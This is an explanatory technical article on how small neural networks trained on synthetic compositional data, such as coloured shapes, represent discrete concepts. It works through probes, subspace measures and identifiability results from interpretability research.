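# Toy models of compositional data: how small transformers and MLPs represent discrete concepts

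## What a toy model of compositional data is and how one is built

A toy model of compositional data is a small neural network that researchers train on artificial data whose hidden structure they designed. A short program, called the generator, picks a value for each of a few hidden properties, such as colour and shape, turns these values into symbols and records them. The network receives the symbols but not the record. After training, the researchers compare the numbers inside the network with the record to check whether and how the network represents colour and shape. The data are called compositional because a fixed rule combines a few parts into many wholes. This work is part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that studies what the numbers inside a trained network represent.

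Researchers use toy models because nobody has a list of the concepts that a large language model really uses. If someone claims to have found "royalty" or "French" inside such a model, nobody can check whether the claim is right. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) addresses this problem for sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's internal vectors into many candidate features. The study tests whether the usual scores for these tools track their real quality, which can be computed only with a synthetic model. The one it uses has 16,384 feature directions, all fixed in advance.

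The training data of a language model are usually unknown. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) starts with prompts that ask ChatGPT to chain several arithmetic steps. Outsiders cannot tell whether a correct answer means the model combined the steps or had memorised something similar. Researchers who generate the training data themselves can list every combination it contains.

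The drawback is that we can only use a toy model to study the kind of structure somebody put into it. A flat grid of colours and shapes, for example, lacks the hierarchy of natural data, in which a spaniel is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026) point out that synthetic datasets for testing interpretability methods typically lack this hierarchical structure.

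### Eight coloured shapes

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, use an artificial language small enough to write out in full. It has two latent factors, which are hidden variables of the generator that each take one of a few values. Colour is red or blue; shape is circle, square, triangle or star. A combination is one value for every factor, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 of them. Suppose that the generator gives each combination a number, in shuffled order:

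| | circle | square | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| **blue** | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

The input "5" does not indicate that 5 shares a colour with 2 or a shape with 3. Whether the network learns to treat these numbers as related depends on how the generator uses them and on how the network works.

### From a token to a prediction

A token is one symbol from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Text models use words or pieces of words as tokens, but here each of the eight numbers is a token. Networks calculate with vectors (lists of numbers), so each token first becomes a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. With positions numbered from zero, token 5 becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0).

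The network then multiplies this vector by its embedding matrix, which has one row for every token. The zeros cancel every row except row 5, which is the token's embedding. Multiplying by a one-hot vector is therefore the same as looking up a row in a table. In lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), for example, the phrase "thanks for all the" becomes the indices 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224, and the model looks up those four rows. The rows start as random numbers, and training adjusts them.

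A multilayer perceptron (MLP) multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the nonlinear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to one, and the network could compute only weighted sums. An MLP has no built-in way to read a sequence, but it can take a pair of tokens. In the blog post *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, boristhebrave (2025) embeds both tokens, adds the embeddings and passes the sum through one hidden layer. The targets are random zeros and ones, so the data have no hidden factors and the network can only memorise. This makes the setup a useful baseline for data with hidden factors.

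Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, describes it as a token embedding, a stack of blocks and an unembedding. Each block holds an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and an MLP layer, which works on each position separately. Neither layer replaces the vector it receives. Each one takes a linear projection of it, computes something, and adds the result back:

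x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

The running vector x at each position is the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so the final vector is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers. At the last position of a context, this final vector is the context representation, a summary of all the tokens so far.

To turn the summary into a prediction, the network holds a second learned vector for every candidate token, its unembedding. The inner product of context representation and unembedding (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up) gives the candidate's score, or logit. Softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, write the whole step as

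p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where f(x) is the representation of the context x, g(y) is the unembedding of the token y, and the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. With three candidates and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Networks that predict a token or a label usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. If that probability was 0.67, the loss is about 0.4. A network that assigns equal probability to all eight coloured shapes has a loss of ln 8, about 2.08. When the target is a number or a list of numbers, the loss is often the squared difference between output and target. Gradient descent then changes every weight, including the embeddings and unembeddings,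 by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Toy networks can be very small. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses a transformer with one layer, one attention head and four-dimensional embeddings. This small size made it possible to train 100 copies from different random initializations, which helps separate the effects of the data from those of the initialization.

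### What the designer of a generator has to decide

Building a toy dataset involves choosing how many factors it has and how many values each factor can take. The number of combinations grows much faster than the total number of values as factors are added. Two colours and four shapes give eight combinations from six values, a difference too small to reveal much. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combines three factors of three values and two factors of four, giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations from 17 values. At this size, a joint representation, in which every combination has its own independent direction, is very different from a factored one, in which each factor has its own subspace. The number of values per factor also limits the possible geometry. A factor with two values gives only two points, which always lie on a line.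 Four shapes could lie along a line, at the corners of a square, or at equal distances as a tetrahedron, and each arrangement would mean something different about how the network relates them.

A generator's factors can be independent or correlated. In the simplest generator, a coin flip sets the colour and a four-sided die sets the shape, so every combination has probability 1/8. The factors are correlated if, for example, 70 per cent of red things are circles but only 10 per cent of blue things are. If the two colours are equally common, seven out of eight circles are red, so shape is evidence about colour. A network could then do fairly well by treating "red" and "circle" as one concept, and correlated factors test whether it still represents them separately. Jiang and colleagues allow for correlations with a graph in which each concept depends directly only on its neighbours. But if red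 things are always circles or squares and blue things are always triangles or stars, "red" and "circle or square" pick out the same examples, and no analysis of the network could determine which of the two it had learned.

The designer of a toy dataset can also be wrong about its true features, because these depend on the statistics of the generated data, not on the variable names in the code. A reader of *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a LessWrong post, worked through the mathematics of its datasets in a comment. In one dataset, the points filled a square evenly, which makes the diagonals, not the two axes, the principal directions of the data. The author agreed with the reader's analysis of another dataset and conceded that its true features were not the intended ones.

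A toy dataset can use a separate token for each value or a composite token for each combination of values. With separate tokens, a red circle enters the network as two symbols, "red" and "circle". With composite tokens, it enters as a single symbol, such as 5. The first design tests whether a network can use the parts it is given, while the second tests whether it can discover from the statistics of the data that tokens have parts. In the generator of Shai and colleagues, for example, the training data doesn't explicitly identify which values token 347 represents.

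*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) cuts each of several hidden quantities into L intervals and combines the interval numbers into one token number, like digits in a numeral, so d quantities give a vocabulary of L to the power d. For the coloured shapes, such a scheme might number red 0 and blue 1, number the shapes from 0 to 3, and use 4 × colour + shape. A blue circle is then 4, and dividing by four recovers its colour. The network can't use this arithmetic, because a one-hot vector keeps only the token's position. Shuffling the token numbers is still an easy precaution, and *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* shuffles its vocabulary so that the numbers don't preserve the order of the categories.

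Zhao and colleagues use an intermediate design. Their network receives a colour token and a shape token, but each names a fine-grained variant, such as dark red or small circle. The plain values "red" and "circle" never appear in the input.

*Pairs, sequences or lists of attributes.* The format of the examples determines where information about the factors can come from.

In a word-pair design, the generator draws two composite tokens that occur near each other, and the frequency of each pair depends on which attributes the tokens share. Suppose a shared colour multiplies the chance rate of a pair by 1.5 and a different colour by 0.5, while a shared shape multiplies it by 1.6 and a different shape by 0.8. The pair (5, 2), red circle and red square, then occurs at 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times the chance rate, and the pair (5, 4), red circle and blue star, at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times. *On the Emergence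 of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) builds its model of word statistics from such products, with one factor for each attribute.

In a sequence design, the network predicts the next token. For example, the shape might cycle through circle, square, triangle and star, while the colour switches with probability 0.1 at each step. The generator could then produce the tokens 5, 2, 7, 4, 3, which stand for red circle, red square, red triangle, blue star and blue circle. The best prediction after token 7 is token 0 (red star) with probability 0.9 and token 4 (blue star) with probability 0.1. The network needs only the latest token to make this prediction. Shai and colleagues use factors whose state stays partly hidden, so a network must combine evidence from many earlier tokens.

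Order can also matter in sequences. "Red circle, blue square" and "blue circle, red square" contain the same four values, so a network that represents only the set of values can't distinguish them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) isolates this problem with a network that reverses short number sequences, so that 2, 1, 7 becomes 7, 1, 2. The content is usually called a filler, and the place it occupies is called a role. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example of the fraction 3/7, where 3 fills the role of numerator and 7 fills the role of denominator. In Ramesh and colleagues' generator, some tokens name functions and the tokens after them are the functions' inputs, so swapping two function names can change the correct output.

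Finally, the input can be an item and the target a list of its attributes. Given token 5, for example, the network should return 1 for red, 0 for blue, 1 for circle and 0 for the three other shapes. This design is useful for studying how the hidden layer arranges the items and which attributes the network learns first. Finding colour at the output would not be a discovery, because the target includes colour and the loss trains the network to match the target.

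Datasets differ in whether each context has one correct answer or several. Zhao and colleagues begin every input with an identification number that occurs only once in the dataset. An example in their format is "412, light red, small star", with red star as its label. Because no context repeats, each has exactly one correct answer, and the loss can fall to zero. Jiang and colleagues let a context specify some concepts and leave others open. If the context says only "red", each of the four red tokens is correct a quarter of the time, so even a perfect network's loss on that context cannot fall below ln 4, or about 1.39.

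The choice of labels matters because it determines whether different inputs share correct answers. A context that fixes "red" and one that fixes "circle" both allow token 5 as a continuation, so their predictions overlap, which favors similar representations. Under one-answer labels, a red circle and a red square share no correct answer, so if a network still represents them similarly, something other than shared answers must be the cause.

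A designer can train a network on all combinations of values or only some. To test whether it can handle a new combination of familiar values, the designer might leave the blue star out of training but keep the red star and the other three blue shapes. Leaving out every star would not test this, because the network would have had no training on stars. A subtler problem arises if the training set contains only red circles, red squares, blue triangles and blue stars. Every value occurs, but no shape appears in both colors, so the data split into two unconnected groups. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) distinguishes training sets in which each part occurs somewhere from those in which the parts also connect.

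With composite tokens, a combination can't be held out of training completely, because the model would have no way to learn what its token means. If token 4 never occurs in training, no update to its embedding will reflect that it stands for blue or star, so the embedding stays as meaningless as it was at the start. A designer can instead withhold the token from certain contexts. Korchinski and colleagues delete particular pairs of words from their statistics but keep the words themselves. In a separate variant, they remove most of the vocabulary, since a natural language doesn't have a single word for every possible combination of attributes. Ramesh and colleagues can hold out much more because their functions have separate tokens. One of their training sets contains just 21 of the 3,125 chains of functions that their notation can express, and in each of those 21, at most one of the five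 steps does anything.

### Why one-hot input favours no structure

Any two different one-hot vectors have an inner product of 0 and are √2 apart, so the red circle is exactly as far from the red square as from the blue star. The input therefore has no similarity structure for a network to copy. If the learned embeddings of the red tokens end up close together, that closeness comes from the training data and the learning process.

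We can check this by renumbering the tokens. If we shuffle the eight tokens, apply the same shuffle to the embedding matrix's random starting rows and to the targets, and train again, we get the same network with its rows in a different order. Nothing in the set-up favors the grouping {5, 2, 7, 0}, the red tokens, over {5, 6, 1, 0}, which is not a natural group.

Many experiments instead use input with one coordinate for each value. With coordinates for red, blue, circle, square, triangle and star, a red circle is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, call this a multi-hot input; with two factors it is a two-hot vector. The inner product of two inputs is the number of values they share. For a red circle, it is 2 with itself, 1 with a blue circle and 0 with a blue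 star. Lippl and Stachenfeld call any input compositionally structured if its inner products depend only on this number.

The choice of encoding has a large effect on learning. In the simplest model, a single weighted sum of the input, one step of gradient descent on an example x changes the output for another input x′ in proportion to the inner product of x and x′. With multi-hot input, training on the red circle therefore also changes the output for the blue circle, but not for the blue star, which shares no features with it. With one-hot composite tokens, training on the red circle changes only the output for the red circle, so the model is a lookup table. A deeper network can transfer what it learns about one composite token to another, but only through layers that the tokens share.

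The eight combinations can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. A weighted sum of one-hot coordinates, plus a constant, can output 1 for one group and 0 for the other in all 35 cases. With multi-hot coordinates, it can do so in only four: the division by colour and the three ways of splitting the four shapes into pairs. A human would call these four divisions meaningful, and using multi-hot input already distinguishes them from the other 31.

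Inputs keep this head start even when their coordinates are scrambled. Redhardt and colleagues encode the same tasks in six ways, one of which multiplies the multi-hot style of input by a random orthogonal matrix, which amounts to a rotation or reflection. No coordinate then stands for a single part, but inner products are unchanged, so inputs that share parts remain as similar as before. Three of the other encodings are nonlinear, and weighted sums of those inputs cannot recover all the parts.

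The neutrality of one-hot tokens also applies only to single tokens. In the design of Zhao and colleagues, "dark red" can appear in the contexts of both a red circle and a red star. All tokens are equally far apart, but these two contexts share a token, so a network that just adds up its embeddings would already represent them as somewhat alike. The network starts with no overlap between inputs only when each input is a single composite token.

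Experiments on how a network stores known features can use inputs that already separate those features. Anthropic's *Toy models of superposition*, for example, gives small ReLU networks one input coordinate per feature and examines what happens when a network has fewer dimensions than features.

### The designs side by side

| Study | What the generator produces | What the design puts to the test |
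|---|---|---|
| Korchinski and colleagues | Pairs of words, each word a string of binary attributes | Whether attribute-by-attribute statistics suffice for word analogies |
| Jiang and colleagues | Contexts that fix some binary concepts, followed by a token that fixes all of them | Whether predicting the token gives each concept one direction |
| Shai and colleagues | Sequences of composite tokens from five factors: independent, chained or not fully separable | Joint against factored representation |
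| Zhao and colleagues | A unique number, a colour variant and a shape variant, with one of eight labels; also two small grammars | Whether shared factors matter when labels never overlap |
| Anthropic | Vectors of sparse features, one coordinate each | Storage of more features than dimensions |
| *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* | Vectors made up of sets of composed features, for a network with two hidden dimensions | Whether a sparse autoencoder returns parts or combinations |
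| *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* | Short number sequences to reverse | How a network ties content to position |
| *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* | Structures of fillers and roles, such as letters in first and second place | Whether vectors inside a network have symbolic structure |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Tokens that name functions, then tokens for the functions to act on | Chains of functions absent from training |
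| Lippl and Stachenfeld | Multi-hot items for addition, context-dependent choice and equivalence tasks | Which tasks extend to held-out combinations |
| Redhardt and colleagues | Tasks that mix a few modules out of many, described in six encodings | Held-out tasks as data and network grow |

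## Reading concepts out with linear maps

After training, the researcher has two tables, each with one row per token. Table A contains the latent values from the generator's record. For the eight coloured shapes, its rows are the two-hot vectors from the previous section, with one column for each of the six values. Table E contains the network's embeddings, with one column per embedding dimension.

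### Embeddings as sums of parts

The simplest relation between the tables is linear, with E equal to AB plus the same constant vector in every row. Each row of B is the vector for one value, and the embedding of the red circle is the constant plus a "red" vector plus a "circle" vector. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, call such embeddings decomposable. They prove that embeddings have this form exactly when the difference between any two of them does not depend on the values they share, so red circle minus blue circle must equal red star minus blue star.

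The value vectors are not unique, because adding the same vector to both colour vectors and subtracting it from all four shape vectors leaves every sum unchanged. Trager and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring the vectors of each factor to add up to zero. The "red" vector then describes red only relative to blue.

Trained embeddings fit this form only approximately. Least squares chooses B and the constant so that the squared distances between the embeddings and their reconstructions add up to as little as possible. If all combinations carry equal weight, the answer needs only averages. The reconstruction of the red circle is the mean of the four red embeddings, plus the mean of the two circles, minus the mean of all eight. The share of variance that the fit explains is

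R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances to the reconstructions) / (sum of squared distances to the overall mean)

and it reaches 1 only if every embedding is exactly the sum of its parts.

A joint representation of the eight combinations of two colours and four shapes spreads over 7 dimensions around their mean. A factored representation needs at most 4, with 1 for colour and up to 3 for shape. For factors with n₁, n₂, … values, the counts are (n₁ × n₂ × …) − 1 for the joint representation and at most (n₁ − 1) + (n₂ − 1) + … for the factored one.

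An R² well above zero can occur without factoring. Suppose the eight embeddings are all equally far apart, as one-hot vectors are. Their variance then spreads evenly over 7 dimensions. The sum of parts captures 4 of these, 1 for colour and 3 for shape, so R² is 4/7, or 57 per cent. The other 3 hold interactions, meaning whatever is specific to a particular combination of colour and shape. A trained network's R² has to exceed 57 per cent before it counts as evidence of factoring. This baseline drops quickly in larger designs. With the 432 tokens of Shai and colleagues, the additive part has 12 of the 431 dimensions, so equidistant embeddings would give an R² below 3 per cent.

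### Why a probe can find anything

Most studies instead use a linear probe, which maps the network's embeddings to the latent values. The probe is a matrix W, again with a constant, such that EW ≈ A. It tests whether the parts can be recovered from the embeddings but, unlike the map from latents to embeddings, not whether the embeddings contain anything besides those parts.

One-hot vectors show that these two tests can give very different results. Stacked together, the vectors form the identity matrix, so W = A is a perfect probe for colour and shape. A perfect probe also exists for every other labelling, even a meaningless one, including all 35 ways of dividing the eight tokens into two groups of four. The same is true of any embedding with enough independent dimensions, and eight tokens need only 7. The widest networks of Shai and colleagues have 480 dimensions for 432 tokens. At that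 width, a linear map can recover all five factors without error even from the random starting embeddings, because their rows are independent. If a researcher fits and tests a probe on the same tokens, a perfect score may reflect only the number of dimensions.

One remedy is to train the network on all the tokens but fit the probe on only some of them, then test it on the rest. Suppose the probe's target is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and we fit it on every token except the blue star. If the embeddings are decomposable, the blue star's embedding equals blue circle + red star − red circle, so the probe's output for it must be −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, the correct label. If the embeddings are one-hot, the blue star's coordinate is zero for all seven tokens used to fit the probe, so the data do not constrain the probe's weight on that coordinate.

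Standard least-squares software sets such a weight to zero, so the probe predicts roughly the average label of the fitted tokens. Four red tokens and three blue ones remain, so this average leans towards red and the probe gets the blue star wrong. By the same reasoning it gets every left-out token wrong, and its accuracy is 0 per cent, although one might expect 50. Holding out one red and one blue token together removes this artefact.

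Probes on context representations are less able to fit arbitrary labels, because there can be many thousands of contexts in a few hundred dimensions. A probe can still succeed by memorizing which label goes with each latest token, so a strict test uses contexts that end in tokens left out of the probe's training data.

Another remedy is a control label that has no business being easy, such as "red circle or blue square". From a joint representation a probe reads it off as easily as colour. From a factored representation no linear probe can, whatever the threshold, because the scores of sums of parts always satisfy

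score(red circle) + score(blue square) = score(blue circle) + score(red square)

The two tokens on the left cannot both lie above a threshold while the two on the right lie below it. Least squares on a factored code still explains a third of this label's variance, because the label is true of half the circles and half the squares but no triangles or stars. The label "red circle, red square, blue triangle or blue star" is a cleaner control because it is true of half the tokens of each colour and each shape. A factored code therefore explains none of its variance, while a joint code explains all of it.

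Small irregularities can spoil this control. If each of eight factored embeddings also has a small component unique to it, a probe with very large weights can amplify these components and fit any label. Shai and colleagues limit such fits by ignoring directions in which the activations hardly vary, choosing the cut-off by tenfold cross-validation.

A probe can also fail because the researcher picked the wrong factor. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Probes for stone colour gave results that could be mistaken for evidence of a non-linear representation, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. In terms of those factors, "black" is a label like "red circle or blue square", because a stone is black if it is mine on Black's turn or yours on White's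 turn.

### Measuring directions, dimensions and similarity

Jiang and colleagues define linearity more loosely than Trager and colleagues, requiring the difference vectors for one concept to point the same way but allowing them to differ in length. The cosine, u · v / (|u| |v|), measures how closely two directions agree, and is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The coloured shapes have four difference vectors from blue to red, one per shape, and the cosine can be averaged over their six pairs. This average is 0 for equidistant embeddings. Comparisons between concepts need more care, because the difference vectors can share an embedding. Red circle minus blue circle and red circle minus red square both contain the red circle, which gives them a cosine of 1/2 even when the embeddings are equidistant.

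The parallelogram test also requires the two differences between red and blue to have equal lengths. It computes red circle − blue circle + blue star and checks whether the nearest embedding is the red star. If all the embeddings are equally far apart, the nearest ones are instead the red circle and the blue star, which are inputs to the sum. Analogy tests therefore usually exclude the three inputs, which makes the test easier to pass. Here that leaves only five coloured shapes, so a random guess is right one time in five.

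Principal component analysis (PCA) counts dimensions. It finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. If λⱼ is the variance along the j-th direction, the first k directions hold the share

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (sum of all λⱼ)

Shai and colleagues report the smallest k for which this share reaches 95 per cent. Equidistant coloured shapes need all seven directions, because six account for only 86 per cent.

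Counting the dimensions needed to hold 95 per cent of the variance can miss a factor. In a two-hot code, stretching the colour difference to six times its length gives colour 96 per cent of the variance, so the count is 1 even though the shapes remain perfectly readable. Uneven data can also lower the count for a joint representation. In the generator of Shai and colleagues, a joint representation has 242 dimensions, but 135 of them hold 95 per cent of its variance, so a measured count has to be compared with 135 rather than 242.

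To find which dimensions belong to which factor, which PCA alone does not show, Shai and colleagues vary one factor while holding the others fixed. They subtract the mean of each group of vectors that differ only in that factor, pool the groups and run PCA on the result. To isolate colour in the running example, the groups are the two circles, the two squares, the two triangles and the two stars. If colour has a single direction, all the pooled vectors lie on one line. With equidistant embeddings, each group adds a direction of its own, so colour takes up 4 dimensions. By the same reasoning, shape takes up 6. These add up to 10, but the embeddings span only 7, so the two factors must share directions. In a factored code, colour takes up 1 dimension and shape takes up 3, which add up to the 4 dimensions the embeddings span.

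Such a match shows only that the subspaces share no direction, although Shai and colleagues treat it as a sign that they are orthogonal. Two lines at 45 degrees, for example, also span 1 + 1 = 2 dimensions. With the 95 per cent threshold, two equally strong lines count as one dimension only if the angle between them is below about 26 degrees.

Subspace overlap measures the angles themselves. The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The next, θ₂, is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. With k for the dimension of the smaller subspace,

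overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when one subspace contains the other. Two lines at 60 degrees have an overlap of 0.25, and the colour and shape subspaces of equidistant embeddings have an overlap of 0.75. In a wide network, low overlap can easily arise by chance. Two random planes in 120 dimensions have an expected overlap of 2/120, less than 0.02. Shai and colleagues take their baseline from an ensemble of randomly initialised networks. They also warn that a good probe cannot replace this measurement, since factors can be readable from subspaces that overlap.

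Representational similarity analysis compares two tables of pairwise similarities. One is the Gram matrix, which holds the inner products between all pairs of representations. The other contains the similarities that a hypothesis predicts. In the semantic hypothesis of Zhao and colleagues, each entry is the number of values that two inputs share, which equals the inner product of their two-hot vectors. Their rival hypothesis assigns 1 to pairs with the same label and 0 to all others. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two tables, taken over all entries.

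With eight equally common labels, the two hypotheses correlate at 5/7 (about 0.71) because same-label pairs have the highest value in both. A network whose labels are equidistant, with no colour or shape structure, therefore scores 0.71 on the semantic hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues control for this by repeating the analysis without the same-label pairs. They also check whether pairs with different labels are more similar when they share a value than when they share none.

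These measures describe how vectors are arranged, but a network may not use that arrangement. To test whether it does, a researcher can add a vector to a representation and observe how the output changes. At the last layer, the effect follows directly from the softmax. Adding αv to the context representation multiplies the odds of token y against token y′ by exp(α v · (g(y) − g(y′))). If the inner product of v with the red-minus-blue difference is 1 for every shape, an α of 2.2 changes the odds of red against blue from even to about 9 to 1. Adding a colour direction should also leave the probabilities of the shapes unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this requirement causal selectivity.

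### What the training objective leaves open

The cross-entropy loss depends on the final vectors only through the inner products f(x) · g(y). Take any invertible matrix M, replace every context representation f by Mᵀf (the transpose of M times f), and replace every unembedding g by M⁻¹g. Since

(Mᵀf) · (M⁻¹g) = f · g

every logit, every probability and the loss stay the same. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions with different geometry.

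Suppose that red minus blue is (1, 0) in the unembeddings of every shape, and circle minus star is (0, 1) in both colours. A suitable M keeps (1, 0) fixed and maps (0, 1) to (1, 1). The colour differences remain parallel to one another, as do the shape differences, but the angle between colour and shape shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees. The context representation (2, 1) becomes (2, −1), and its logits are still 2 higher for red than for blue and 1 higher for circle than for star.

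Only exactly parallel vectors keep the same cosine under every such change. The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98. If M⁻¹ stretches the second axis tenfold, they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. So a cosine of 0.98 is a property of one trained network and does not follow from its predictions.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that any claim about linear representation should state which changes of coordinates count as mere changes of description. It also points out that difference vectors and probes transform differently, although code stores both as lists of numbers. After the change of coordinates in the example above, the unembedding differences for colour and shape are (1, 0) and (1, 1). A probe on the unembeddings that responds to colour and ignores shape must then point along (1, −1), and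 the matching shape probe along (0, 1). The differences are 45 degrees apart, while the probes are 135 degrees apart. Shai and colleagues use the span of the probe weights as a factor's subspace when the factors depend on one another and cannot be varied separately. Because probes and difference vectors transform differently, that subspace need not be the one that the difference vectors span.

The table lists the measures for equidistant embeddings and for a two-hot code. The last column shows which values stay the same when M changes the coordinates of the vectors.

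| Measure | Equidistant | Two-hot | Same after any M? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of embeddings explained by latents | 0.57 | 1 | Only a value of 1 |
| R² of a colour probe, same tokens | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| R² of a probe for the balanced control label, same tokens | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Average cosine between colour differences | 0 | 1 | Only a value of 1 |
| Components for 95% of variance | 7 | 4 | No |
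| Overlap of colour and shape subspaces | 0.75 | 0 | No |
| Gram matrix against count of shared values | 0.71 | 1 | No |

One proposed fix is to choose a better inner product. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes the causal inner product of Park and colleagues, under which concepts that can vary separately are perpendicular. A common estimate of it uses the covariance of the unembeddings. This amounts to whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. Whitening removes the effect of M, apart from rotations and reflections.

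*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* notes that whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal. The problem is worse in small toy models, where whitening makes any eight independent vectors equidistant, regardless of their original positions. If the eight vectors are decomposable, whitening makes colour and shape perpendicular whatever the original angle was, so a right angle after whitening is not evidence about the network.

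Predictions depend only on the differences between unembeddings, because adding one vector to all of them shifts every logit of a context equally and the softmax cancels the shift. A context representation can therefore change in any direction perpendicular to all these differences without affecting the prediction. With eight output tokens, the differences span at most 7 dimensions, so at least 57 dimensions of a 64-dimensional final representation have no influence on the output, although a probe can read them. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that when models feed their own latent vectors forward, perfect token predictions do not guarantee that those vectors are correct, since the vectors can drift in directions that have no effect on the logits computed from them.

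In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) work out exactly which pairs of f and g give the same predictions. Earlier work had settled the case that meets the diversity condition, where the context representations and the unembedding differences both span the whole space. In that case, two networks of equal width with the same predictions differ only by an invertible linear map. Marconato and colleagues show that without this condition, linear maps connect only the parts of the two networks that affect the predictions. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold in all networks with the same predictions or in none. Their example of such a property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

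Parallel differences correspond to conditional independence in the model's predictions. For the coloured shapes, f(x) · (g(red circle) − g(blue circle)) is the log-odds of red against blue among circles in context x. If the vectors f(x) span the space, g(red circle) − g(blue circle) equals g(red star) − g(blue star) exactly when the odds of red against blue are the same for circles and stars in every context. Equal odds for all shapes mean that colour and shape are independent given the context. If red things are mostly circles and blue things are mostly stars in even one context, the vectors g cannot all be exact sums of a colour vector and a shape vector.

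Trager and colleagues prove this equivalence for models that match images with text and note that much of the argument also applies to language models. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) studies the link between geometry and statistics for softmax models in general.

### When next-token prediction determines the latents

Agreement between networks does not show that either of them represents the generator's factors. A latent factor is identifiable if the observed data determine it up to some stated freedom, such as a linear map. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove an approximate result of this kind for discrete factors that may depend on one another in any way. In their model, a combination c generates both the context x and the next token y, and the network has learned the true next-token probabilities. The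 context representation is then approximately

f(x) ≈ C · [log p(c | x) for every combination c] + constant

where C is a fixed matrix. For the coloured shapes, the list in brackets holds eight log-probabilities, from red circle to blue star.

If the next token is a composite token, the result follows almost immediately. The probability of a combination is then the probability of its token, and the softmax already makes differences of log-probabilities linear in f(x). The theorem is more useful when several combinations can produce the same token, but it then needs more assumptions. The context and next token together must nearly determine the combination. Given the context, swapping one of the proof's reference tokens for another must change the log-probability of a combination only slightly, and this change must be smaller the more nearly the context and token determine the combination.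 Finally, the unembedding differences must span the whole representation space, which eight tokens cannot do in 64 dimensions.

The assumption that beliefs are similar shrinks the approximation error, but it also shrinks the term the theorem is about, because the matrix C is built from the differences between what the reference tokens reveal about the combination. The approximation is informative only where the error shrinks faster than that term.

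The theorem also explains why difference vectors align. If two contexts differ in one binary concept and make the values of the others nearly certain, their representations differ along a single direction for that concept. The size of the difference depends on how strongly each context supports its value of the concept.

In simulations, *I Predict Therefore I Am* draws binary latents from random causal graphs, scrambles their one-hot codes and converts them to binary variables. It then trains a network to predict hidden variables from the visible ones. Linear classifiers predict the latents more accurately as the number of observed variables grows, and they work across graphs of different density. This agrees with the theorem, but more observed variables would help most methods because they carry more information about the latents.

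The test on language models uses 27 counterfactual pairs, each differing in one binary concept. For each concept, it scales the difference vector and the weights of a linear classifier to length 1, then computes all 27 × 27 inner products. For Llama-2 and Pythia models, the resulting matrix is close to the identity. This is weaker support than it looks, because arbitrary vectors would produce much of the same pattern. A classifier trained on the same pairs tends to point along their difference, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

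Eight log-probabilities, one for each combination, still describe the factors jointly. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives a version with a separate set of log-probabilities for each factor, which for the coloured shapes means two for colour and four for shape. The representation is again approximately a linear mixture of these six numbers plus a constant. The theorem supports linear readout, but it does not require the mixture to be orthogonal or otherwise determine the angles between factors.

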